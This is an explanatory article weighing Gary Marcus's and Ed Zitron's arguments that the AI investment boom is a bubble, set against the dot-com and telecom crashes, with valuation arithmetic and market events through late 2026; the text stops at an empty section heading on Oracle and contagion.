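# Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron on the AI bubble and the dot-com crash

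## Financial bubbles, the dot-com crash and the two critics

Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron are two of the best-known critics of the investment boom in artificial intelligence (AI) that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since August 2023 that investors pay too much for companies built on large language models (LLMs). These models, which underlie ChatGPT and its rival Claude, learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and code. Marcus thinks they are too unreliable and too easy to copy to earn the money their owners need. Zitron, a publicist who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast, has argued since March 2024 that AI costs far more than it can bring in. He criticizes OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), its competitors, and the "hyperscalers", the largest owners of data centers, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Both men call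 the boom a bubble and compare it with the crash in internet shares that began in March 2000.

### What makes a price a bubble

The usual definition of a bubble compares an asset's price with its fundamental value, which is what its future earnings are worth today. According to Brunnermeier's *Bubbles* (2008), the price in a bubble exceeds that value because owners believe they can resell at a still higher price. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of the academic literature, found that most authors compare the price with expected future cash flows, while others look only at how the price behaves. In the argument over AI, "bubble" mostly means a period when assets trade far above what their future earnings can justify, though the technology behind them may still be useful.

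Suppose a company sells appointment software that works well and that its customers, dentists, like. It takes in $30 million a year, spends $10 million a year on staff and electricity, and has bought $40 million of servers. The servers are capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets, so accountants spread their cost over the years they are expected to last. This is called depreciation. If the servers are expected to last four years, depreciation is $10 million a year and the company makes an annual profit of $10 million. If they last only two years, depreciation is $20 million a year and the profit is gone, even though the software and the revenue are the same.

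Suppose the four-year estimate is right, and an investor wants a return of 10% a year. If the profit never changes, the company is worth $100 million to that investor. If the profit grows, the standard formula divides next year's profit by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. Growth of 5% a year makes the company worth $10 million / (0.10 − 0.05), or $200 million. Growth of 8% makes it worth $500 million.

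Now some excited investors pay $50 million for a tenth of the shares. Their purchase sets the company's valuation, the total price investors put on it, at $500 million. (For a company on the stock market, the share price sets the valuation.) The software does well, and profit doubles to $20 million a year and stays there. The company is then worth $200 million, so the investors have lost 60% of their money, less any profits they collected along the way, even though the dentists still have good software. The $500 million valuation was not obviously unreasonable. It amounted to a forecast that profit would grow 8% a year forever, which nobody could have proved wrong at the time.

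Some economists doubt that outsiders can identify a bubble at all. Econlib's *What Are Bubbles?* sets out the objection that thousands of traders look for mispriced shares, so a lasting bubble would mean they were all missing a chance to profit. One answer, which Brunnermeier includes among the main families of models, is that betting against a bubble is hard. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, and loses money for as long as the price keeps climbing.

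### Capability, profitability, price and timing

"AI is a bubble" can mean at least four things. It can be a claim about capability (the models cannot do what their makers promise), profitability (selling them costs more than it brings in), price (investors have valued the companies too highly) or timing (prices will fall soon). Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another.

A capable product may never make money. If a rival can copy the dental software in a month and sell it for half as much, the original company must cut its prices too, and the benefit goes to the dentists. The company lacks a moat, an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy and that lets it keep its prices up. A profitable company may still be overpriced, as the dental firm was at $500 million. Conversely, a clumsy program that earns $1 million a year is a fine investment at a price of $5 million. IEEE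 ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) quoted Roger McNamee, a co-founder of the technology investor Silver Lake Partners, as saying that the AI industry could match the most successful technology products in history and still not justify what companies were investing in it.

Timing is the hardest of the four. Charles Schwab's *What Is a Market Bubble?* describes how the economist Robert Shiller warned Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, in December 1996 that share prices were irrationally high. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, roughly doubled over the next three years or so. It then lost nearly half its value, but even at the bottom it was higher than on the day of the warning, so an investor who sold that day and waited to buy back at a lower price would not have had the chance. The Star's *Fed’s bubble blind spot is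 cause for anxiety* (2026) recalls a 2002 speech in which Greenspan said it would be desirable to find ways of identifying bubbles early, but saw slim prospects of success. Marcus told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, that he thought every day about a line usually credited to John Maynard Keynes, that markets can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent.

### The crash of 2000 to 2002

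The Nasdaq Composite, the American share index most closely associated with technology, rose 86% in 1999, according to Goldman Sachs. It closed at a record 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, then fell 78% to 1,114.11 by October 9, 2002. Over the same period, the S&P 500 fell 44% and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 27%, according to BenefitsPRO's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013). The Nasdaq had to rise more than 350% to recover its losses, and it did not set a new record until April 23, 2015, according to Fortune's *Nasdaq supasses internet bubble peak to set new record* (2015).

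During the boom, young internet companies rushed to hold initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. American companies must first disclose their finances in a filing called an S-1, so investors could read about the losses, but many bought anyway. Pets.com came to symbolize the period. It began selling pet supplies online in November 1998, listed its shares on the Nasdaq, advertised during the 2000 Super Bowl with a sock-puppet dog, and closed in November 2000. Its sales had risen fast, but it never made a profit. Kelsey Piper draws the usual lesson in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026), which is that the internet grew even bigger than its enthusiasts imagined, but Pets.com closed before that happened.

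Amazon's shares rose 21-fold between the start of 1998 and their 1999 peak, then lost 92% between 2000 and 2002, before the company came to dominate online retail. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the internet and Amazon, but still had to sit through a loss of nine-tenths of their money.

The telecommunications bust overlapped with the fall in internet shares but was a separate event with its own causes. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and ties both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. Builders of fiber-optic networks widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. But Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at Bell Labs, found that it doubled only once a year for most of the 1990s boom,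 according to IEEE ComSoc.

According to the Dallas Fed, companies spent about $90 billion laying some 39 million miles of fiber in the United States between 1997 and 2001. Fordahl (2002), reporting for the Associated Press, gave nearly the same figures. These are miles of glass strand, and a single cable may hold hundreds of strands, so the trenches were far shorter. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share of fiber carrying data at 5% in June 2001, and The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* estimated in January 2002 that 95% was still "dark", or unused. Many builders had run out of money before they could connect the "last mile" to homes and offices.

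The 95% figure overstates the waste. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that digging is expensive and fiber is cheap, so a sensible carrier buries many more strands than it needs and lights them as traffic grows. Some analysts told Fordahl in early 2002 that there was no true glut, because most long-haul routes between big cities were filling up. Prices are better evidence of trouble. Charles Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, reports that a link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002. A company that had borrowed against the 2000 price could not repay its debt at the 2002 price, even if its cables were full.

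PSINet and 360networks failed in 2001, Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July. IEEE ComSoc also lists Qwest among the fallen giants, but Qwest avoided bankruptcy, as did Level 3, a fiber builder whose shares dropped 95%. Network equipment makers suffered as badly as the carriers. According to the Dallas Fed, an index of their shares fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, erasing $793 billion. Some of them had lent customers money to buy their products, a practice called vendor financing, so when a carrier failed, its supplier lost both the loan and the customer. Demand for telecom services never collapsed, however. In slides on the crash, Odlyzko noted that the industry's total revenue from services was still rising while its suppliers failed.

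The evidence on what happened to the idle fiber is weaker than popular accounts suggest. According to IEEE ComSoc, much of it sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming took up a good part of the surplus in the early 2010s. Odlyzko's impression, in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023), was that much of the fiber from around 2000 never carried any traffic because better fiber came on the market, and that later builders, at least in some cases, reused the empty conduit instead. Odlyzko asked other engineers for solid data on this, so neither account deserves much weight.

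### Gary Marcus

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, calls him one of the best-known skeptics of generative AI. In 2014 he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Joyner (2017), in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*, reported that Marcus launched the AI lab Uber built around the company. He left soon afterward. His later work includes the company Robust.AI and the books *Rebooting AI* (2019) and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024).

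Marcus's objection to LLMs long predates the boom. He dates his public criticism of neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to 1992. He favors hybrid systems that combine them with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he describes LLMs as one tool among many in such a system, and expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with humanlike reasoning abilities, to arrive eventually through some approach other than making LLMs bigger.

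In that essay Marcus was answering the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had written in December 2024 that it was "fun" to be an AI skeptic and that Marcus's arguments lend academic credentials to people who want to believe AI is fake. Marcus replied that his skepticism had brought him ridicule from leading figures in the field and hate mail from their followers, and that he had held the same views long before the public cared. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that he does it for money or comfort. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that he has a personal stake in being proved right. He has argued for a rival approach for thirty years, so his reputation depends on the failure of the current one, and in the same essay he complains that Newton avoids giving him credit for seeing important things early.

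### Ed Zitron

Zitron comes from public relations. He runs EZPR, a media relations firm for technology companies, whose clients in 2021 included Skydio and SmartNews, according to PR After Hours' *Ed Zitron on What PR Pros Get Wrong About Media Relations* (2021). His newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, and he hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech* announced his book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, for late 2026.

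Zitron became interested in AI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the employees rallied around him in a way that reminded Zitron of a cult. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), Zitron says he then looked for figures on what AI earned and found that almost nobody published any. A 2024 report that OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year led him to focus on AI's finances. Much of his writing since then uses leaks and filings to estimate the costs of training, which is building a model, and inference, which is running it each time someone uses it.

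The companies prefer to talk about revenue, and they often annualize it by scaling up recent revenue, usually one month's, to a full year. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was bringing in $2 billion a month, which is $24 billion annualized. The $24 billion is not what the company earned in any actual year.

Critics have named two interests that might color Zitron's work, one of which is his PR firm. In *Anti-AI hyperbole*, Doug Belshaw found it unsurprising that the head of such a firm would write against AI hype. Zitron told the podcast host Guy Kawasaki that he keeps his writing separate from his client work and takes only clients he respects. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he says that he owns no stocks, holds no short positions and does nothing for clicks. Owning a PR firm gives him little reason to want AI shares to fall, unless a client would gain from it.

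The other is the audience, which is the more serious charge. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, argues that Zitron's anger drives engagement, and quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski on how writers get attention for edgy positions until those positions become their personal brand. (Luu discloses holding AI shares only through index funds, along with some early-stage investments that contain relatively little AI.) Zitron answers that he was attacking technology bubbles as early as 2021, before AI was the subject. Having no shares to sell doesn't answer the charge, because a newsletter, a podcast and a book all depend on an audience that wants more of the same, though this dependence isn't evidence about whether his calculations are right.

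Marcus and Zitron know each other's work, so their agreement is not fully independent. Zitron credits Marcus with spotting early that LLMs were bringing diminishing returns, and Marcus lists Zitron among the skeptics he thinks Newton should have mentioned. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Zitron for the Carnegie Endowment, put Marcus among the critics of the technology and Zitron among the critics of the finances, then asked whether someone who believes there is a bubble must also think the technology is bad. Zitron called the answer multifaceted. He allowed that LLMs are not a bad idea on their face, but criticized their cost and unreliability. Marcus had separated these questions more carefully in his reply to Newton, arguing that a person can doubt that bigger LLMs will lead to AGI, doubt the business model because it lacks a moat, and still consider the tools powerful enough to be dangerous.

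## Gary Marcus's case that AI valuations will collapse

Marcus argues that LLMs make errors, that making the models bigger will not remove those errors, and that customers will pay only so much for a product they cannot trust. He also argues that the companies build their models in much the same way, so none has a lasting advantage over the others and they have to compete on price. Investors have nevertheless valued them as though one were about to build AGI, and Marcus expects valuations to fall once investors notice these problems.

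Marcus made most of this case in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. He pointed out that valuations were based on trillion-dollar markets, while the whole field's revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. He accepted that revenue could grow a thousandfold but called this "mighty speculative". He expected programmers to keep paying, because they know how to find and fix a model's mistakes, and thought marketers who need a lot of mediocre copy would too, but he didn't think either group could support the valuations. Web search looked like a larger market, but the models' tendency to make up facts, known as hallucination, was a serious obstacle there. He thought that if nobody could fix it, generative AI probably wouldn't make a trillion dollars a year.

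In a second essay that month, Marcus also argued that AI companies lacked moats. He later summarized the argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026): every company was following the same path with similar techniques and data, so OpenAI would lose its lead, price wars would break out, and profits would be hard to come by.

### Errors and reliability

In 2023 Marcus traced the errors to the fact that LLMs produce likely text, which is sometimes false. He had been complaining about them for 22 years and saw no concrete reason to expect a fix soon. In a later essay, he blamed the lack of a "world model", an internal picture of the world that a program could check its statements against. Without one, he argued, LLMs cannot be reliable, which limits their profits.

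The models have improved a great deal since then. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

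Both figures fall short of reliability. At 41.3%, the agent still does worse than a professional on most projects, and a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. If we assume for simplicity that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, one that succeeds half the time at 27 hours will succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The same calculation for March 2025 gives under a minute. Marcus was right that errors would remain, but they have become much rarer on tasks of any given length, and the question for a business is how rare they need to be.

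Marcus credits gains like these to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters that run the programs a model writes, rather than to scaling. One of the year's most famous results partly supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a conventional program checks every step. The checker makes the result trustworthy even if the model made mistakes along the way, but it did not find the proof. Much of the work people want from AI has no such checker. One of Marcus's examples in 2023 was a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research and was reprimanded by a judge.

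This reply supports Marcus's theory of AI more than his forecast about prices. Customers pay for the whole system, tools included, and have no reason to care which part produces the result. If LLMs with symbolic tools become reliable enough, the companies can sell them for the uses he thought were out of reach. However, any competitor can attach a code interpreter to a model, so the tools don't protect a company from competition.

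### What customers will pay

The 2023 essay was too pessimistic about revenue. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. If "hundreds of millions" meant $500 million, OpenAI alone now brings in about 100 times as much as the whole field did then.

Revenue also outgrew a later estimate by Marcus. In August 2025 he told Lichtenberg that OpenAI had taken in $1 billion in July and might have half the market, which would give the sector about $25 billion a year. He thought this made no sense when investors valued nearly 500 AI startups at $2.7 trillion. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's annualized revenue alone was twice his figure for the sector, but still a twentieth of the $1 trillion a year he had used as a benchmark in 2023.

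It is less clear whether the customers are getting their money's worth. Marcus cites many studies that found little return on companies' spending, and what he calls the Klarna effect, in which a company makes extravagant claims about AI and then rehires humans. Lichtenberg mentions a widely discussed MIT survey that found that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing, but the survey dates from summer 2025, before most of the improvement described above. Some of Marcus's evidence is even weaker. He wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage in November 2026, but Microsoft said that AI was not the cause, according to the Associated Press.

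### Moats and price wars

Marcus's predictions about competition have held up better. In October 2026 he wrote in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had forced price wars. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported in November that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the American companies adopting such models. OpenAI's revenue hardly grew in October and November. Xinhua reported that it was nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, after a muted response to its latest model. A company with a strong moat could probably withstand one unexciting release more easily.

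Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with Marcus's case. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, Marcus (2026) noted that the company's revenue grew 147% in the second quarter of 2026 but "a mere 47%" in the third. He blamed the slowdown on Chinese competitors and the decline of "tokenmaxxing", a craze for using as much AI as possible. Growth did slow, but revenue that grows 47% a quarter more than quadruples in a year, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times its first-quarter revenue. Such growth is odd for a company in a price war if it has no advantage over its competitors.

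Still, revenue growth doesn't show whether a company has a moat. Suppose the price of an AI task falls by 90% and customers buy 50 times as many. Revenue rises fivefold, but if each task costs as much to run as it sells for, the seller earns nothing. Profits are better evidence of a moat, and so far they support Marcus, who counts at most one profitable quarter for Anthropic and considers it an anomaly.

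For the same reason, optimistic forecasts about AI's customers don't refute him. Lichtenberg reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI's efficiencies would be worth $920 billion a year to S&P 500 companies. If AI companies have to keep cutting prices, most of that money will go to the buyers, like the dentists whose software got cheaper.

### What the valuations assume

In 2023, Marcus thought that the fundamental error was treating generative AI as equivalent to AGI, and that talk of imminent AGI was driving up valuations. Some investors probably reason this way. *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, the notes to a podcast episode about Marcus's views, says venture capitalists are betting that one of the AI companies will eventually build AGI.

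But the prices don't require AGI. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, based on the Associated Press's figures for the first day of trading. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would need Anthropic to make $150 billion a year if its profit never grows, or $75 billion next year if profit grows 5% a year forever. These are enormous sums for a company that has hardly made a profit, but an investor could expect them from software agents that fall well short of AGI. Marcus therefore needs to show that profits on this scale won't arrive, and his best argument for that is the lack of a moat.

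How far AI valuations would have to fall to prove Marcus right depends on when he called them too high. In August 2023, he doubted that OpenAI could justify a valuation of $29 billion. Investors in its latest funding round valued it at $750 billion or more. If it lost 78% of that value, as the Nasdaq did in the dot-com crash, it would still be worth at least $165 billion, more than five times the valuation he doubted. Even a 92% loss, like Amazon's, would leave at least $60 billion. OpenAI would have to lose about 96% of its value to fall back to $29 billion.

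Marcus could therefore still have been wrong about 2023 even if a crash shows he was right about 2026. The comparison slightly overstates how well OpenAI has done, because it has sold new shares since then. Part of the increase is cash from later investors, and the early investors own a smaller percentage of the company. The result would be different if OpenAI could not pay its bills and its shares became worthless.

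### Timing calls from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, Marcus wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had just predicted a 2025 collapse in an essay for *WIRED* and already wished he hadn't. He now said it was going to be "days or weeks from now, not months", and thought it would likely come before the end of the year. He meant a financial collapse, in which investors would stop putting in money at the same rate and companies worth billions might fold, but the technology would survive.

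It didn't happen. A year later Marcus, in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, acknowledged that until recently enthusiasm had kept rising whatever he said. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing, and he wondered whether the mood was changing. He made no firm prediction, since share prices depend as much on unpredictable crowd psychology as on fundamentals, but he told Lichtenberg, "We are off the cliff." A sell-off that month took $1 trillion off the value of the S&P 500, but the index soon rose again after the Federal Reserve chair hinted at an interest rate cut.

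In September 2025 Marcus called the excitement over Oracle's contract to supply OpenAI with computing power "peak bubble", and he then named 2026 as the likely year of the collapse. He also vowed to bet against OpenAI's shares if it ever went public, according to The Stack's *Gary Marcus vows to short OpenAI as bubble noise mounts*. He hasn't had the chance, because OpenAI has put off its IPO until 2027. Such a bet would give him a financial interest in being right as well as a reputational one. By August 2026 he had stopped giving dates, but in *Two ways it might all fall apart* he still expected a collapse "sooner or later", either suddenly or as a slow fizzle.

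The "peak bubble" call was a very good prediction for Oracle but a poor one for the market as a whole, which kept rising for another year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement and AI Market Risk* (2026) dates the peak to October 6, 2026. Marcus's argument about errors and moats doesn't imply a date, and his mistake in 2024 was to attach one. In November 2026 he wrote that the timing had always been a matter of psychology and that he "couldn't really say" when investors would notice, which is hard to reconcile with "days or weeks". No rise in prices could ever disprove a prediction of collapse "sooner or later". The newsletter writer econjared took a more defensible position in *Updating our AI bubble call* (July 2026), writing that if there was a bubble, it was still inflating, and that nobody could say when it would pop.

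### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares were already falling when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after reports that raised national security concerns. Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China, and in December senators questioned Huang about their suspected diversion, according to Xinhua. On November 13 Marcus admitted that "hypey valuations" had lasted much longer than he expected, but thought the end might finally be near. He wrote that over six months Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 54%. He named Huang's troubles and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections as the triggers. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. He expected Nvidia to stop financing its customers, and repeated that companies without a lasting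 advantage over competitors could not make enough profit to keep buying chips.

Others disagreed at the time. Thompson's *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (2026) answered with a firm no, though Nvidia's market value had dropped nearly 40% since October. The Nasdaq then lost 10% in the week of Anthropic's IPO, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). On November 23 Nvidia reinstated Huang. Mowshowitz says President Trump had intervened because the market had dropped so far. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reported that the week was Wall Street's best in more than a year. But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

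The damage was large but uneven. 24/7 Wall St. put the S&P 500 11.6% below its October peak in late November and the Nasdaq 18.1% below. That is a long way from 78%. The individual companies Marcus named did much worse, and his figures for them hold up:

- Oracle had fallen about 61% since the "peak bubble" call when he wrote on November 16, and it has fallen further. It closed at $97.52 on December 4, its first close below $100 since May 2023. By the arithmetic of Phillips (2026), in *One of the Worst Decisions in Business History*, $25,000 put into Oracle on September 11, 2025 had shrunk to about $7,900, a loss of 68%.
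- CoreWeave traded at $50.75 on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75* (2026). It recovered to $56.93, then fell 16% from there, as the German market report *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026) records. That leaves it at about $48, slightly lower than when Marcus wrote.
- Nvidia rebounded less than its investors might have hoped from Huang's return. It lost another 7.81% on December 4, when Xinhua reported that it was expected to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

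Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose. Marcus had said on November 10 that he would not invest in the IPO himself, and on November 13 that the company, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. The offer price valued it at almost exactly $1.5 trillion. The shares first traded at $111.50, according to *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026), another German market report. On the same day, Marcus (2026) described another rough day on Wall Street in *It doesn’t look Anthropic’s IPO is going to save the tech industry*.

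Marcus looked right for a week, as the shares sank as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Then they rallied, and on December 3 they stood at $121, 46% above the $83 offer price, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). At that price the company is worth about $2.2 trillion, more than the valuation Marcus thought it could no longer reach. Two weeks of trading are weak evidence of what Anthropic is worth, but they are hard to reconcile with "game over". Marcus had allowed for another outcome on November 16, when he wondered whether people would simply leap from one fad to another.

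The events of November are also weak evidence for his explanation. A scandal at Nvidia could have lowered AI share prices even if every model were reliable and every company had a moat, and the shares recovered when Huang came back. The fall on December 4 fits his account better. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) linked it to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centers. Those doubts grew after the report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that afternoon even though more of its stocks rose than fell, so investors were selling AI companies in particular.

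## Ed Zitron's case that AI companies cannot cover their costs

Zitron argues that AI companies lose money on almost everything they sell, so growth increases their losses. In his view, the models stopped improving much some time ago, and customers get too little from them to pay their full cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle have made commitments that assume enormous future revenue, and he expects them to run out of ways to pay once investors lose patience. He also thinks OpenAI's failure would hurt its suppliers and the ordinary people who own shares in them.

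Leaks, company results and Anthropic's S-1 now make it possible to check much of what he says.

### From "Peak AI" to doubts about revenue

Zitron published "Have we reached Peak AI?" in March 2024. As Piper recounts in *The Argument*, Zitron quoted companies that had told investors AI was adding nothing to their revenue, and asked whether the models would ever get good enough to change that. He thought they wouldn't, and wrote that summer that generative AI was "peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". Later that year, in "The Subprime AI Crisis", he predicted that the boom would collapse and feared that the collapse could be "ruinous to big tech".

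Zitron's premise about the models has aged worst, since they can now complete much longer tasks. In November 2025 he still told Bateman that the models "aren't getting better". By August 2026 he had softened. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) conceded that LLMs can do "more" than they used to and can speed up small pieces of work, but he called their cost inexcusable. His economic case can survive this concession because it is about costs.

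As the number of paying customers grew, Zitron began to question whether the revenue was real. Piper thinks he did this because the business case against AI companies had become too hard to make. When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was taking in $2 billion a month, Zitron compared the company to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. He wrote that he had no proof, but would bet that OpenAI counted free usage as sales. His own later figure makes that unlikely, since in November *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month.

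Zitron's complaints about annualized revenue are much better founded. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion, and in October the Financial Times put it at $50 billion. The higher figure was gross because it included all sales through cloud companies such as Microsoft, while OpenAI normally counts only its own share of them. In *Annualized Enron Rate*, Zitron (2026) quotes the Financial Times's report that OpenAI had earlier described the $70 billion as "net". That was a serious misstatement, whoever was responsible. Zitron is also right that a company can choose its best period to annualize, and that the result means little when customers pay by use and can stop at any time.

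He is less convincing about Anthropic, which does count such sales in full. He cites a Reuters report on its S-1, according to which 47% of its 2025 revenue came from sales made by Google and Amazon. They keep 16% of those sales, so subtracting their share would lower Anthropic's revenue by only about 7.5%. He also repeats a newsletter's claim that some investors had multiplied Anthropic's revenue for July 31 by 365. The newsletter's author admitted not remembering the result, so this is little better than a rumor.

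### Inference, training and future commitments

Zitron thinks AI companies' revenue does not cover even inference, let alone training or the payments they have promised to make later. He told Bateman that, according to documents he had seen, OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on inference between January 2024 and September 2025. He calculated OpenAI's minimum revenue from the 20% share it pays Microsoft, and concluded that inference alone cost two or three times what the company took in.

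That ratio now looks far too high. In July 2026 Zitron published an essay called "Let AI Burn". *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*, a summary on the Chinese-language financial site cnyes, says that he cited what were described as OpenAI's audited accounts, which showed revenue of $13.1 billion for 2025. He had earlier put OpenAI's inference bill from Microsoft at about $8.6 billion for the first nine months of 2025. At the same rate, the full year would have cost about $11.5 billion. OpenAI would also have owed Microsoft about $2.6 billion as its share of revenue, leaving a loss of roughly $1 billion before training and salaries. The true loss was probably larger because usage was growing, but it was far below two or three times revenue.

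Epoch AI, a research group, came to a more favorable conclusion about GPT-5. According to The Argument, Epoch's analysts added up the model's costs and revenue over its whole life and found that it earned more than it cost to serve, but that OpenAI replaced it before it had earned back its development costs. Zitron's documents end less than two months after GPT-5 came out, so his figures and Epoch's could both be right.

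If Epoch is right, revenue covered the cost of inference but not training. Piper complains that Zitron rejects this distinction as another way for the companies to mislead people. Zitron has a point, though. If OpenAI stopped training new models, many of its customers would switch to a competitor, so training is a regular cost of staying in business. Piper makes much the same argument, and thinks the race to release new models could bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic.

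Zitron denies that falling prices mean falling costs. He told Bateman that the companies were subsidizing their users and would eventually have to charge what the models cost to run. He calls this the "subprime AI crisis", because startups that had built their products on cheap AI would suddenly face bills they couldn't pay. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis* (2025), he argued that higher prices would drive away even loyal corporate customers. But subsidies can't account for the whole fall in prices. Piper says that a model as good as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what GPT-4 cost at its release, and Zitron himself told Bateman that Chinese developers were finding ways to train models cheaply. OpenAI's bills have kept rising because people use much more AI, and use newer models.

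The latest results partly support Zitron's claim that growth deepens the losses. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That is more than half its operating loss for all of 2025, which was about $21 billion on spending of $34 billion, according to the accounts Zitron cites. However, its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.60 in 2025 to $1.09 in the third quarter of 2026. The real improvement may be smaller, because "adjusted" results usually leave out some costs. Still, the ratio wouldn't have improved at all if OpenAI simply lost a fixed amount on every sale.

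"Let AI Burn" also gives a much larger net loss for 2025, $38.5 billion. Nearly $18 billion of that must come from items outside the $34 billion of spending. OpenAI burned only about $9 billion in cash that year, according to the same summary. How long OpenAI can last depends on its cash, so the net loss is a poor guide to it.

In *Running Dry*, Zitron argues that investors will soon stop providing cash. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but in late October it raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, and The Wall Street Journal reported "tepid interest" from some large investors. Zitron says the $11 billion would not cover even three months of OpenAI's computing costs. The shortfall is good evidence for his view that investors' patience has limits. OpenAI's annualized revenue has hardly moved from $50 billion since that fundraising.

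But the essay also contains figures that make an early bankruptcy unlikely. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. It then received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank, which with the $11 billion makes about $149 billion. If it has used up $10.9 billion a quarter since March, it had roughly $127 billion left at the end of September, counting the October money, which is enough for nearly three years at that rate. This is a rough estimate, because an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. Some investors were also still willing to fund AI. Two weeks after Zitron wrote that the well was running dry, they paid about $81 billion for Anthropic's shares in its IPO, according to the Associated Press.

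Zitron's strongest argument is about OpenAI's future spending commitments, and it doesn't depend on his claims about inference. He told Bateman that OpenAI had a $300 billion deal with Oracle and computing deals worth $1.2 trillion in total. The Oracle deal alone equals six years of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate, and the total equals 24 years. OpenAI can probably renegotiate or delay some of these deals, but it can't pay for all of them unless its revenue grows several times over or investors supply hundreds of billions more.

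### Oracle, the hyperscalers and the risk of contagion

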